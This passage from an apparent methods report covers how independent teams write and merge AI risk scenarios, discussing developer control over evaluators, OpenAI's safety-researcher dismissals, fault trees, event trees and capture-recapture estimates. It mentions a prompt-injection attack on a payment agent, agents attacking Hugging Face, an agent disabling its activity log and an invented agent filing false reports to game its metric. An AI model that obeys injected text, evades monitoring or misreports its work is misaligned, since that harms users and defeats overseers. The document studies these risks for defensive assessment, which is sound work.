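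Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

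Neither reply fully contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI's answer about the "full text" does not rule out control over parts of it. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October, and a week later the company announced that it had no veto over METR's findings.

Redaction can still leave readers with little to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could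 not discuss. The report describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories announced in October. Either this report had different terms, or the categories were wider in practice than they sounded.

A developer can also keep evidence private without redacting anything, and a contract that regulates only redactions would not cover this. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

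Scenario teams can avoid some of these disputes by publishing a version that describes any secret steps only in general terms and giving the full version to the commissioner. Usually only one or two steps depend on a secret, such as the kind of message that a monitoring system misses. This approach also suits scenarios about biological weapons, where the details could help an attacker.

Developers can also control publication by delaying it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles that OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication. That is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit the next day, but an open-ended delay for a list of scenarios could push publication past the model's release. One benchmark is the EU's Code of Practice, under which a developer may normally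 delay publication by no more than 30 business days when outside evaluators study models already on the market.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Written access rights are of little use if employees are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

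Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He added that nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that a letter from the three researchers said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

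OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said it had also uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not say what the breach was. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter on the need to preserve monitoring and remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

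Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. The effect on other employees may be the same either way, because none of them has seen a public account of which conversation broke the rules. CNBC reports that Balesni said publicly that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. His claim is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

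Under the November terms, Apollo can publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and makes sense for factual findings, but scenario writers need a looser rule. A team that writes a scenario in which staff ignore an alert is not claiming that they do, so it should be able to include the scenario without the developer's confirmation, as long as the text does not present the employee's remark that prompted it as fact.

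### Who decides which scenarios count

An evaluator can have excellent access and still work only on dangers that the developer selected. None of the scopes announced in October and November includes writing a list of scenarios. Apollo, for example, will assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
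- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are important claims about one kind of danger. If Apollo confirmed all four, the assessment would still contain nothing about ransomware gangs.

METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the selected training run. Transluce will examine the coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which is closer to looking for harms that OpenAI has missed, though a gap in the tests is not the same as a missed harm. At Anthropic, METR is free to report on risks and incidents, which would let it raise scenarios that the company left out. But its published reviews of Anthropic's August risk report each assess a section that Anthropic wrote, such as "Risks from automated R&D".

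OpenAI's definition of this work a year earlier had the same limit. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator can only confirm a claim that someone has already made, usually the developer.

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information.

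The appendix lets a developer skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. The second is when the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that uses either exemption must justify it in its report to the EU's AI Office.

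Under the first exemption, a new model counts as similarly safe only if it raises no materially different risk scenario that the developer can reasonably foresee. A developer that looks less hard for new scenarios can therefore avoid outside testing more easily. Scenarios from an independent team could make that harder, because a developer that has received a plausible new scenario can't easily say that it foresaw none.

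### Contract terms that a commissioner can check

Promises of "deep access" or "editorial independence" are too vague to enforce. Each term below is listed with a warning sign that a commissioner can look for in letters, logs and drafts.

| Contract term | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| The developer supplies a listed set of documents, model versions and incident records by a fixed date | Records arrive only after the team points out gaps |
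| The developer gives a written reason for every refusal, in a log that the team may publish | The log is empty, but the team's notes contain unanswered requests |
| The team chooses whom to interview, and no manager or observer attends | Every interviewee comes from the developer's list |
| Employees receive written rules on what they may discuss, and the developer tells the commissioner if it disciplines anyone over contact with the team | Employees cancel interviews or ask to speak only off the record |
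| The team may write about any harm, whether or not the developer's framework covers it | Every scenario fits under a heading in the developer's own risk report |
| The developer redacts only in categories that the contract lists, and labels each cut | The most common label is simply "confidential" |
| The commissioner receives the full text on the same day as the developer | The commissioner gets the redacted version |
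| The team may publish after a fixed number of days, even if the developer has not finished its fixes | The developer asks for a second extension, or the model comes out first |
| The team may always state what it could not examine | The report mentions "limited access" but names nothing specific |

A warning sign is a reason to ask questions and does not prove bad faith. Employees sometimes cancel interviews because they are busy, and a team may cover only the developer's headings because the headings are good. The commissioner should check for these signs while the team is still working, when a missing transcript or a blocked interview is easier to fix.

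The contract also needs to let the team deliver the scenarios it has written so far, together with the refusal log, if the developer cuts off access halfway through. Otherwise a developer that dislikes the early drafts could block the whole list by ending the visit.

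## Writing the scenarios

The blind round comes before the informed one to guard against anchoring, the tendency for the first answer people see to influence their later answers. The students and mechanics in the car experiment were dividing up percentages, not writing scenarios, but a writer who starts from a developer's five headings has the same problem, because nothing on the page points to a sixth.

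Some anchoring is deliberate. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI staff usually make the first decisions about which areas outside testers should cover, because the staff have seen the early results. Ideally the testers also get starting hypotheses, which "can anchor the findings". This makes sense for testers who have two weeks and need to know where to look, but a scenario team should look in places that nobody at the company suggested.

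### The blind round

Blind writers still need basic facts about the product. The commissioner can give them a short description of what the model does, which tools it can use and who will have access to it, along with a few days to try it. They should not yet see the developer's risk framework, safeguards or test results. Even the test results would show them what the company is worried about, because the company chose which tests to run.

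Writers who follow AI closely will already have read the published frameworks, so no round is completely blind. A ransomware investigator or an epidemiologist may have read less of them. The commissioner can ask all members to list what they have read about the developer, and check later whether those who had read the most wrote the most familiar scenarios.

Members can also anchor each other, and the first person to speak at the first meeting may set the direction for everyone. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had a similar concern when they asked experts for probabilities in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Their experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and then revise them. Scenario writers can work in the same order, with each member drafting alone for a week before anyone shares their work.

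At the end of the round, the team gives the commissioner a dated copy of its list. The developer should not see the list before handing over its own material, because it could otherwise tailor its briefing to the drafts.

The blind round takes time. In the European bank tests described below, outside specialists typically spend about four weeks gathering intelligence, and a blind round of that length would take up a quarter of a four-month contract. Some of the work will rest on wrong guesses about the product, and the writers can't yet learn from the developer's incident records. Many of their scenarios will also duplicate the developer's. These duplicates have some value, because a scenario that outsiders reached on their own supports the developer's list better than their agreement after reading it.

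### The informed round

In the informed round, the team reads the developer's incident records and test results, then the descriptions of its safeguards, and finally the developer's own scenarios. Reading these last gives the writers a chance to draw their own conclusions from the evidence.

The team records every change to its blind list and the reason for it. Some invented entries show how this works:

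| Scenario in the blind round | What the team learned | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent empties a small company's bank account | Only a few large customers can connect the model to payments | Rewrote the scenario for a large customer |
| A gang spreads an attack over many accounts | Staff say that their monitoring links related accounts | Kept the scenario and added a step in which the monitoring fails |
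| An agent deletes a hospital's patient records | The product cannot change or delete any records | Withdrew the scenario, unless the product changes |
| None | An agent once switched off its own activity log | Wrote a new scenario |

The second and third entries follow different rules. A team can withdraw a scenario if the product can't do what the scenario requires. If a safeguard is the only obstacle, the team should keep the scenario, because safeguards can fail, and account for the safeguard later when estimating the scenario's probability. Withdrawn scenarios stay in the record, since the next version of the product may make them possible.

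If a team withdraws a third of its scenarios after one meeting with the monitoring staff, the commissioner should ask what evidence the team saw. If the team changes nothing, it may not have read the material.

### Backward from a harm

A fault tree starts with a harm and works back to its causes. The writer puts the harm at the top and lists what could directly cause it, joining causes with OR if any one of them is enough and with AND if they must occur together. The writer then breaks down each cause in the same way until the causes are small enough to check.

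Suppose the harm is that several hundred clinics which share billing software can't treat patients for a week. A small tree might be:

clinics closed = backups fail AND (criminals lock the software OR a faulty update breaks it)

The writer then looks for the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the harm, which engineers call minimal cut sets. This tree has two: an attack with failed backups, and a faulty update with failed backups. Each outlines a scenario. The second doesn't require a criminal, since an AI coding agent might have written the update, and a writer who began by thinking about hackers could easily have missed it. The tree also shows that better backups would help in both cases.

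Fault trees work well for finding new causes of a known harm, but they don't help teams find harms that nobody has put at the top of a tree. Teams can partly make up for this by taking harms from lists unrelated to AI, such as an insurer's categories of loss or the UK's National Risk Register, which compares threats from pandemics to cyber attacks. Trees also have trouble with causes that feed back into each other, as when two companies each cut their testing because the other has. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a warning from Koessler and Schuett that the fishbone diagram, a similar backward method, is poorly suited to competitive dynamics.

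### Forward from a hazard

An event tree starts with a single event and follows its possible consequences. It splits wherever a safeguard might work or fail. For example, an AI agent that pays a company's invoices might read a document with hidden instructions to send the money elsewhere. Three safeguards could stop the payment:

1. The agent ignores the instructions.
2. If it obeys them, a monitor flags the payment.
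3. If the monitor flags it, an employee stops it in time.

The money is safe if the agent ignores the instructions or the employee acts in time, and lost if the monitor misses the payment or the employee reacts too late. The writer should continue past the loss and ask whether the company can still pay its staff. The writer should also examine the endings in which the money is safe, because an employee who stops the payment by shutting down the agent may stop every legitimate payment that day as well.

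Writers still need starting events. Engineers get them from guidewords in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). As Ziosi and colleagues explain, a team applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a system, then asks what could cause the resulting deviation and what would follow. Applying "no" to a monitor's records might suggest a fault that leaves the monitor running with nothing to read, while applying "more" to an agent's emails might suggest an agent that sends ten thousand instead of ten.

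An event tree can make safeguards look more independent than they are. An expired password might disable both the monitor and the alert to the employee, even though they appear on separate branches. To draw the tree, the writer also has to know which safeguards exist, so event trees are more useful in the informed round than in the blind one.

### A grid of actors, targets and vectors

A grid lists the possible actors, targets and vectors (types of attack), then combines every actor with every target and vector. Writers who use one have to consider combinations they would not otherwise have thought of.

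Murray and colleagues, at SaferAI, use a grid to choose scenarios for AI-assisted cyber attacks. Their actors come from a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. Their targets are sectors of critical infrastructure, such as finance and healthcare, and their vectors come from an analysis of real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks. These lists give 560 combinations, too many to model in detail, so the researchers prune them in two ways:

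- History: they favour scenarios that have been common in the past, while adding a few novel elements for variety.
- Plausibility: they remove unusual or unrealistic combinations, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target.

They choose scenarios from what remains to cover the ways AI could help attackers, whether by improving their skills, letting them attack more often or making new kinds of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts check the choices.

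Pruning scenarios makes the work manageable, but it can remove the cases that an independent team is hired to find. A hobbyist attacking a defence target is implausible because hobbyists lack the skill, but the assessment should determine whether an AI model supplies that skill. Past incidents are also an unreliable guide. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may favour events that attracted publicity over those that were likely or severe.

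Rare cases can add up to a substantial risk. Suppose a team discards 500 combinations, each with an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in a year. The chance that at least one happens that year is about 9.5%. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that many current estimates may be lower bounds on the risk if the chosen scenarios cover only part of the possible harms.

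Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they favour historically common scenarios over novel ones, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with an AI worm. They argue that this bias may be justified over the next 12 months because novel scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk in that time. But in July 2026, less than a year after their paper, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The grid's scale of attackers runs from hobbyists to states and doesn't include an AI agent acting on its own, so this kind of attack was missing before any pruning began. The incident shows that a novel scenario can happen within a year, though it doesn't show that such scenarios make up much of the total risk.

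An independent team can keep the grid but prune it differently. It can add "something else" to each list and give a reason for every group of combinations it removes. It can also draw some discarded combinations at random and try to write a serious scenario for each. If 50 of 500 discarded combinations deserved a scenario, a random draw of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time.

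### Aspect by aspect through the system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a search that starts with the AI system's features rather than with attackers or famous disasters. Jackson and colleagues describe the search's four categories of "aspects": capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system's tools and permissions let it do) and the areas of life the system could affect.

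Assessors ask how each aspect could act as a bottleneck and how it interacts with the others. They also ask what could go wrong if the system is good at something, or bad at it. They then trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and back from areas of harm to the features that make those harms possible.

An agent that can publish software updates without review may send a faulty update to every customer if it writes poor code. If it writes excellent code, its managers may stop checking its work, and its first serious mistake will reach every customer. People can easily miss the second scenario when they think of capability only as a help to criminals.

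The search also covers permissions and the setting in which people use models. Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' safety frameworks address these less systematically than what models can do and how they tend to behave. Permissions and setting often determine whether a mistake affects one person or thousands of customers.

The drawback is the number of combinations, since a list of 40 aspects has 780 possible pairs. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios "potentially overwhelming". The categories can also make the search seem more complete than it is, a danger Koessler and Schuett see in risk taxonomies generally. A team could limit the work by searching permissions and settings thoroughly and spending less time on capabilities that the developer already tests.

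### Open-ended exploration

Writers can also use the model without a plan and look for anything that surprises them. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A writer working back from a list of known harms might never have thought of this.

A surprising model behavior becomes a scenario only when the writer adds its consequences. For example, an AI model on a customer-service line might answer a caller in the caller's own voice, and the company might later treat the recording as proof that the caller agreed to a contract. The writer can then ask who would rely on such recordings and how often the model imitates callers.

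Ahmad and colleagues suggest that an early version of the model without safeguards can suit open-ended discovery, although later changes may make the findings obsolete. The team should therefore also test the release version, if there is one.

Exploration is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a team that holds 2,000 conversations has only an 18% chance of seeing it. A few days of use will also miss harms that appear only after months of use or across millions of users, such as a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on the model. Fault trees are better for those harms because the writer can start from the harm without having observed it.

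### What a scenario record contains

Every scenario should be recorded in the same format, whichever method produced it, so that other people can check it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that published AI risk scenarios usually don't cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. A form with a space for each part of the chain makes the gaps visible. The two records below are invented. The first expands the clinic example, and the second involves no bad intentions.

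| Field | Misuse: clinics lose their records | Unintended behaviour: missed water inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Cause or actor | A ransomware gang with two competent programmers | An AI agent that schedules inspections for a water company and files the reports |
| Preconditions | The gang can rent the model; several hundred clinics share billing software; many lack recent backups | The company judges the agent by how many inspections it closes; the agent can close one without a technician's signature |
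| Steps | The gang finds a flaw with the model's help and locks the clinics' systems; the clinics turn patients away while they recover | Technicians fall behind; the agent closes overdue inspections using old readings; managers see a good record and cut staff; nobody notices a treatment fault for weeks |
| Harm | A week of cancelled care, with deaths among patients who cannot wait | Several thousand people fall ill, and some frail people die |
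| Assumptions | The gang could not find the flaw as quickly without the model; the developer does not notice the gang's accounts in time | The agent treats closing inspections as its goal; no separate sensor raises the alarm |
| Evidence that would refute it | With its safeguards off, the model does not help similar programmers find comparable flaws; or the clinics show in a drill that they can work on paper for a week | The agent reports backlogs honestly in realistic tests; or the company has an alarm that works without the agent |

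The last field is the hardest to fill in and the most useful to the developer, who can use it to decide which test to run. Trying to fill it in also exposes scenarios that nobody could disprove. For example, "The model might one day deceive its users" has no obvious refutation until the writer specifies which users, what they are deceived about and what happens as a result.

The team should also record how low the rate of the predicted behavior must be before it would drop the scenario. Suppose the water company's agent files no false reports in 300 realistic tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or ten false reports per thousand inspections.

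Too much detail can make a scenario easy to dismiss. If the developer shows that the model can't find flaws in billing software, it has addressed the clinic scenario as written, but the gang could attack appointment software instead. The red team should therefore record which details are essential and which are only examples. Murray and colleagues also have to choose a level of detail when they divide an attack into steps. They generally stop dividing when an expert could estimate each step, and leave out steps that the attack could succeed without. They warn that finer divisions inevitably miss some of the other routes an attacker could take.

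Each record should also state who wrote it, in which round and with which method, and what changed afterwards. A commissioner can test whether reviewers read the records carefully by planting a false precondition in one, which would take little effort. Murray and colleagues used a similar check, though on only one reviewer, a cybersecurity expert. They falsified three of twelve probability estimates before sending them to the expert, who objected to all three.

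### How outsiders write threat scenarios for banks

European banks already have to use outside scenario writers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), large banks and certain other financial companies must undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers attack their live systems the way real criminals or hostile states would. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) reports that these tests are required at least every three years. The European Central Bank (ECB) has adopted TIBER-EU, a European framework for such tests, for the large banks it supervises.

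One group, the "threat intelligence provider", studies who might attack the bank and writes the scenarios, and a second group, the testers, turns these into attacks. A small control team inside the bank manages the exercise, while the staff who defend its systems don't know about it. A public authority oversees each stage.

The current independence rules come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025):

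- The scenario writers must always come from outside the bank, although the testers may be its own employees in some tests.
- The bank contracts the writers for each test.
- They may not defend the bank's systems at the same time, or provide other services that could create a conflict of interest.
- If one company supplies both writers and testers, the two groups must be separate, and the writers may not report to the testers' side.
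- The writers' team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in threat intelligence and another member with at least two.

In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire a provider that doesn't meet all the rules on conflicts and experience, if it takes and records steps to reduce the resulting risks.

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), the provider generally drafts a longlist of at least six scenarios that together cover all the important functions in the test. The head of the bank's control team then selects at least three, after considering the provider's recommendation and the authority's views. Together, the final scenarios must include an interruption of service, a corruption of data and a leak of confidential information.

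The guidance tells writers not to rely on historical data alone and to think about what attackers will do next. But at most one selected scenario may be a "scenario X", which anticipates a future threat rather than drawing on intelligence about current attackers. This limit makes sense for banks, because criminals attack them constantly and leave plenty of evidence. Frontier AI models have a much shorter history, so a similar limit would exclude too much of an independent team's work. The small total number of scenarios in a bank test doesn't transfer well either. The European Commission sets a minimum of 12 weeks for the attack phase of a bank test, so each extra scenario is expensive. An AI risk assessment can examine many scenarios on paper and test only some of them.

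Separating the writers from the testers is worth copying, because testers who write their own scenarios may choose attacks they already know how to carry out. Another useful rule requires the provider to explain why it left out any type of attacker. An AI scenario team could likewise explain why it discarded any part of its grid.

These writers are outsiders, but the bank keeps a lot of influence over their work. It contracts the provider and gives it the bank's own threat assessment before the provider begins. The bank's control team comments on the draft report and makes the final selection of scenarios. The authority's involvement limits the opportunity for abuse, but an AI developer with the same powers could steer a team towards familiar threats without breaking a rule.

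### Language models as scenario writers

A language model can produce scenarios much faster than people. It could draft a paragraph for each of the 560 combinations in SaferAI's grid, including those that a human team would discard to save time. It could also check finished records for missing preconditions or unexplained jumps between steps.

Murray and colleagues tried language models on a related task, estimating probabilities. Their human experts needed up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model, so the researchers also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its answers closely followed the trends and reasoning of one of the two human groups they compared it with. This is encouraging for routine analysis, but a language model that reproduces experts' existing views may not help much with scenarios the experts have missed.

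When a language model writes scenarios quickly, repetition can also be harder to notice. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model's estimates depend heavily on its training data, and they cite research that found a bias towards well-represented contexts. Scenarios are likely to have the same problem, since the training data contains far more about stolen passwords than about failures at water companies. Asking the model to write as five invented people may vary the emphasis, but all five would draw on the same training data.

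A team can check for repetition by asking a model for scenarios in batches of 50 and counting how many in each batch are new. If the first batch contains 30 distinct scenarios and the fifth adds only two, further batches are probably not worth the time. The drop would show that this model has few new scenarios left to produce, which is weak evidence that the list is complete. Models from other developers may add new scenarios, although much of their training text is probably the same.

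Using the assessed developer's model to write the scenarios creates a conflict of interest. The developer decided how the model talks about danger, and training that makes it refuse requests about biological weapons could also make its scenarios on that subject vague. If the team is assessing whether the model deceives its overseers, it would be relying on that same model to list the ways the deception could happen. Jackson and colleagues raise a similar concern about circularity in using language models to estimate the risks of AI, and warn that the problem may grow as models become better at recognising evaluations.

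If the team uses the model through the developer's service, its drafts pass through the developer's computers, and the developer may be able to read the blind list before it is finished. A contract can forbid the developer from reading the drafts, but the team can avoid the risk by running a different developer's downloadable model on its own machines.

The assessed model is more useful in the informed round, after the commissioner has received the blind list. The team can give the model a finished scenario, ask for the strongest objections, and check each one against other evidence. The team should also mark every scenario that began with a language model. Otherwise, if two teams used the same model, their agreement could be mistaken for independent discovery.

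## Merging the lists and estimating what is missing

After both rounds of writing, the commissioner has several overlapping lists, which someone other than the developer should merge into one scenario set. If the developer files "an agent hides its mistake from managers" under "an agent makes a mistake", the deception drops out of the assessment without anyone having to reject it.

*Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing* (Lauesen and Musgrove, 2005) describes two ways to merge evaluators' lists of the problems they found in a website or program. A combined list mentions every problem once, even if only one evaluator found it. A common list contains only the problems that all the evaluators accept, and people rarely make one because it takes so much negotiation. A scenario set should be a combined list, because a commissioner who appoints teams with different knowledge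 should expect them to find different threats.

### Matching the scenarios

The merging takes five steps:

1. A clerk who won't do the matching removes the teams' names, shuffles the records, splits any record that contains two scenarios, and joins any that one team wrote twice.
2. Coders label every scenario on the same fields: cause or actor, model capability, target, main steps, safeguards that have to fail, and harm.
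3. Two coders, working separately, compare scenarios from different lists and mark each pair as the same, a variant or different. Lists of 24 and 20 scenarios make 480 pairs, but the labels quickly rule out most of them.
4. The coders calculate how often they agreed, and only then discuss the pairs they disagreed on. If they can't settle a pair, both scenarios stay in the set.
5. Each team reads the merged versions of its own scenarios and can object if a merge has lost something.

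The coders should not know which team wrote each scenario, because a coder who admires one team may treat its version as the original and the others as copies. The clerk keeps a private record of each scenario's team and round for use in the estimate below.

For cyber attacks, coders can take labels from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps real attackers take. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control. In those areas, coders have to write their own labels and test them on a few scenarios first.

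The hardest decision is whether two similar scenarios are the same. A useful test is whether a safeguard that stops one would also stop the other. The safeguard has to be specific, since cancelling the release would stop every scenario on the list. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar rule for failures in testing, which counts a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures wouldn't prevent it.

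Here is how coders might compare three invented scenarios with the earlier one in which a gang finds a flaw in clinics' billing software:

| Scenario from another team | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The gang finds the flaw in appointment software instead | Same | The steps and safeguards are identical, and the type of software is only an example |
| The gang has the model write emails that trick receptionists into giving away passwords | Variant | A monitor that looks for people searching for software flaws would miss the emails |
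| An AI coding agent writes a faulty update that shuts the clinics | Different | There is no attacker, so monitoring customers' accounts would not help |

A coder who matched on harm alone would merge all four scenarios into "clinics close for a week", and the developer could then answer with one test of whether the model finds software flaws. Each variant should therefore have its own record, linked to the others. The developer can still cover several variants with one test if it shows that the test applies to each.

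The coders can compare the merged set with the developer's own list in the same way, to see which scenarios are new to the company. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically enumerate misuse scenarios, so the developer's list may be incomplete.

### How much coders disagree

Usability research suggests that matching is less reliable than it looks. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (Hornbæk and Frøkjær, 2008), 52 novice evaluators matched the same set of problem descriptions, each using one of four techniques, such as grouping problems with similar solutions. The techniques produced different numbers of unique problems and put different descriptions together.

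In a separate study, Hornbæk and Frøkjær compared the matches that 50 novices made, alone and in teams, with those of ten experts. The three sets of matches implied similar amounts of overlap between evaluators, but individuals, teams and experts "fundamentally disagree" about which problems were similar. The researchers suggest giving up the assumption that a correct matching exists. That may go too far for scenarios, because engineers can sometimes test whether a safeguard stops two scenarios. But two commissioners could merge the same lists differently and both have good reasons.

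Agreement between coders is also easy to overstate. Suppose each coder marks 10 of the 480 pairs as the same, and they agree on 6 of them. They disagree on only 8 pairs, so they agree 98% of the time, but mostly about pairs that obviously don't match. Of the 14 pairs that at least one coder matched, they agree on just 43%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The report should give all three figures. MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* recommends measuring agreement before the coders discuss their differences, because discussion hides how much they disagreed.

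### Estimating what two teams missed

The overlap between two teams' lists gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios neither team found. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose team A writes 24 scenarios in the blind round, team B writes 20, and the coders settle on 8 matches. Team B found 8 of team A's 24 scenarios, or a third. If it found a third of all the scenarios there are, its 20 scenarios are a third of 60. This simple calculation tends to be too high when the numbers are small, and it fails if there is no overlap. Chapman's formula corrects for this:

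N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here a and b are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of matches and N is the estimated total. In the example, N = 25 × 21 / 9 − 1, or about 57. The teams found 24 + 20 − 8 = 36 distinct scenarios between them, so they missed about 21.

Now suppose both teams had read the developer's threat model before writing. Their lists are just as long, but they share 12 scenarios instead of 8 because both teams took ideas from the same document. That leaves only 32 distinct scenarios, and the estimates fall to about 39 scenarios in total and about 7 missed. The set looks more complete, even though it contains fewer scenarios, because the teams were less independent. The clerk should therefore base the estimate only on the blind-round lists. Scenarios from the informed round still go into the set.

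Loose matching has the same effect. The two coders above agreed on 6 matches before their discussion, and at least one of them saw a match in 14 pairs:

| Pairs counted as matches | Matches | Distinct scenarios | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those both coders matched | 6 | 38 | 74 | 36 |
| Those they settled on after discussion | 8 | 36 | 57 | 21 |
| Any that either coder matched | 14 | 30 | 34 | 4 |

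The teams' work is the same in every row, so a developer could make its assessment look nearly complete just by choosing the loosest rule. The commissioner should therefore set the rule before the coders start and publish the estimates under all three rules.

Chance adds more uncertainty. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting a range because it tells readers more than a single number. The usual formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate is:

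(a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

With 8 matches, the standard error is about 11, and a rough 95% range for the total number of scenarios runs from the 36 already found to about 79, so the teams may have missed anywhere from almost none to about 43, which is more than they found.

A commissioner can check the estimate against a third team's list. If 21 of 57 scenarios are missing, a team that writes 20 should add about 7 new ones. If it adds 15, the first two teams probably had more in common than anyone realised, or the third team knows about very different things.

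Another common way to report overlap is to divide the number of scenarios on each team's list by the number of distinct scenarios found, but this overstates how much each team found. Team A would score 24 of 36, or 67%, but if the true total is 57, it found only 42%. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* points out that a lone evaluator would always score 100% on this measure. Researchers more often use "any-2 agreement", the number of problems that two evaluators share divided by the number they found between them. Here it is 8 of 36, or 22%.

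### When the assumptions fail

Chapman's formula doesn't require the teams to be equally good, but it does assume that they work independently and that all scenarios are equally easy to find. Scenarios are not. Take the earlier split between familiar and obscure scenarios, in which a team finds 90% of one half and 10% of the other. With 60 scenarios in all, two teams would on average get these results:

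| Teams | Scenarios found | Missed | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same background | 35 | 25 | 1 |
| Opposite backgrounds | 55 | 5 | 95 |

The better pair of teams gets a much higher estimate of missing scenarios. A low estimate may only mean that the teams share blind spots, and a high one may mean that the commissioner chose them well. A commissioner should never use the estimate to decide when to stop searching, and should compare two exercises by their estimates only if the teams were similar.

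The formula also assumes a closed population, which means both teams draw from the same fixed collection of scenarios. If the developer gives the model access to email after team A has finished, team B can write scenarios that team A could not have found. Both teams therefore need the same product description, the same version of the model and the same period to consider, such as the first year after release.

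Even then, scenarios can't be counted like animals, because the total depends on how finely the coders divide them. A writer can always split one scenario into two, for example by changing the day on which it happens. Li and colleagues simulate the extreme case, in which 5% of an AI system's sessions contain a failure and every failure counts as a new kind. The chance of finding a new kind of failure in the next session then stays at 5% however long the testing lasts.

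Testers who can sample ordinary use can estimate what is missing more reliably. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen, and testers can check the limit as often as they like without invalidating it. Li and colleagues tried the method on records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents and sorted the failures into 538 kinds. Testers who labelled every session correctly needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

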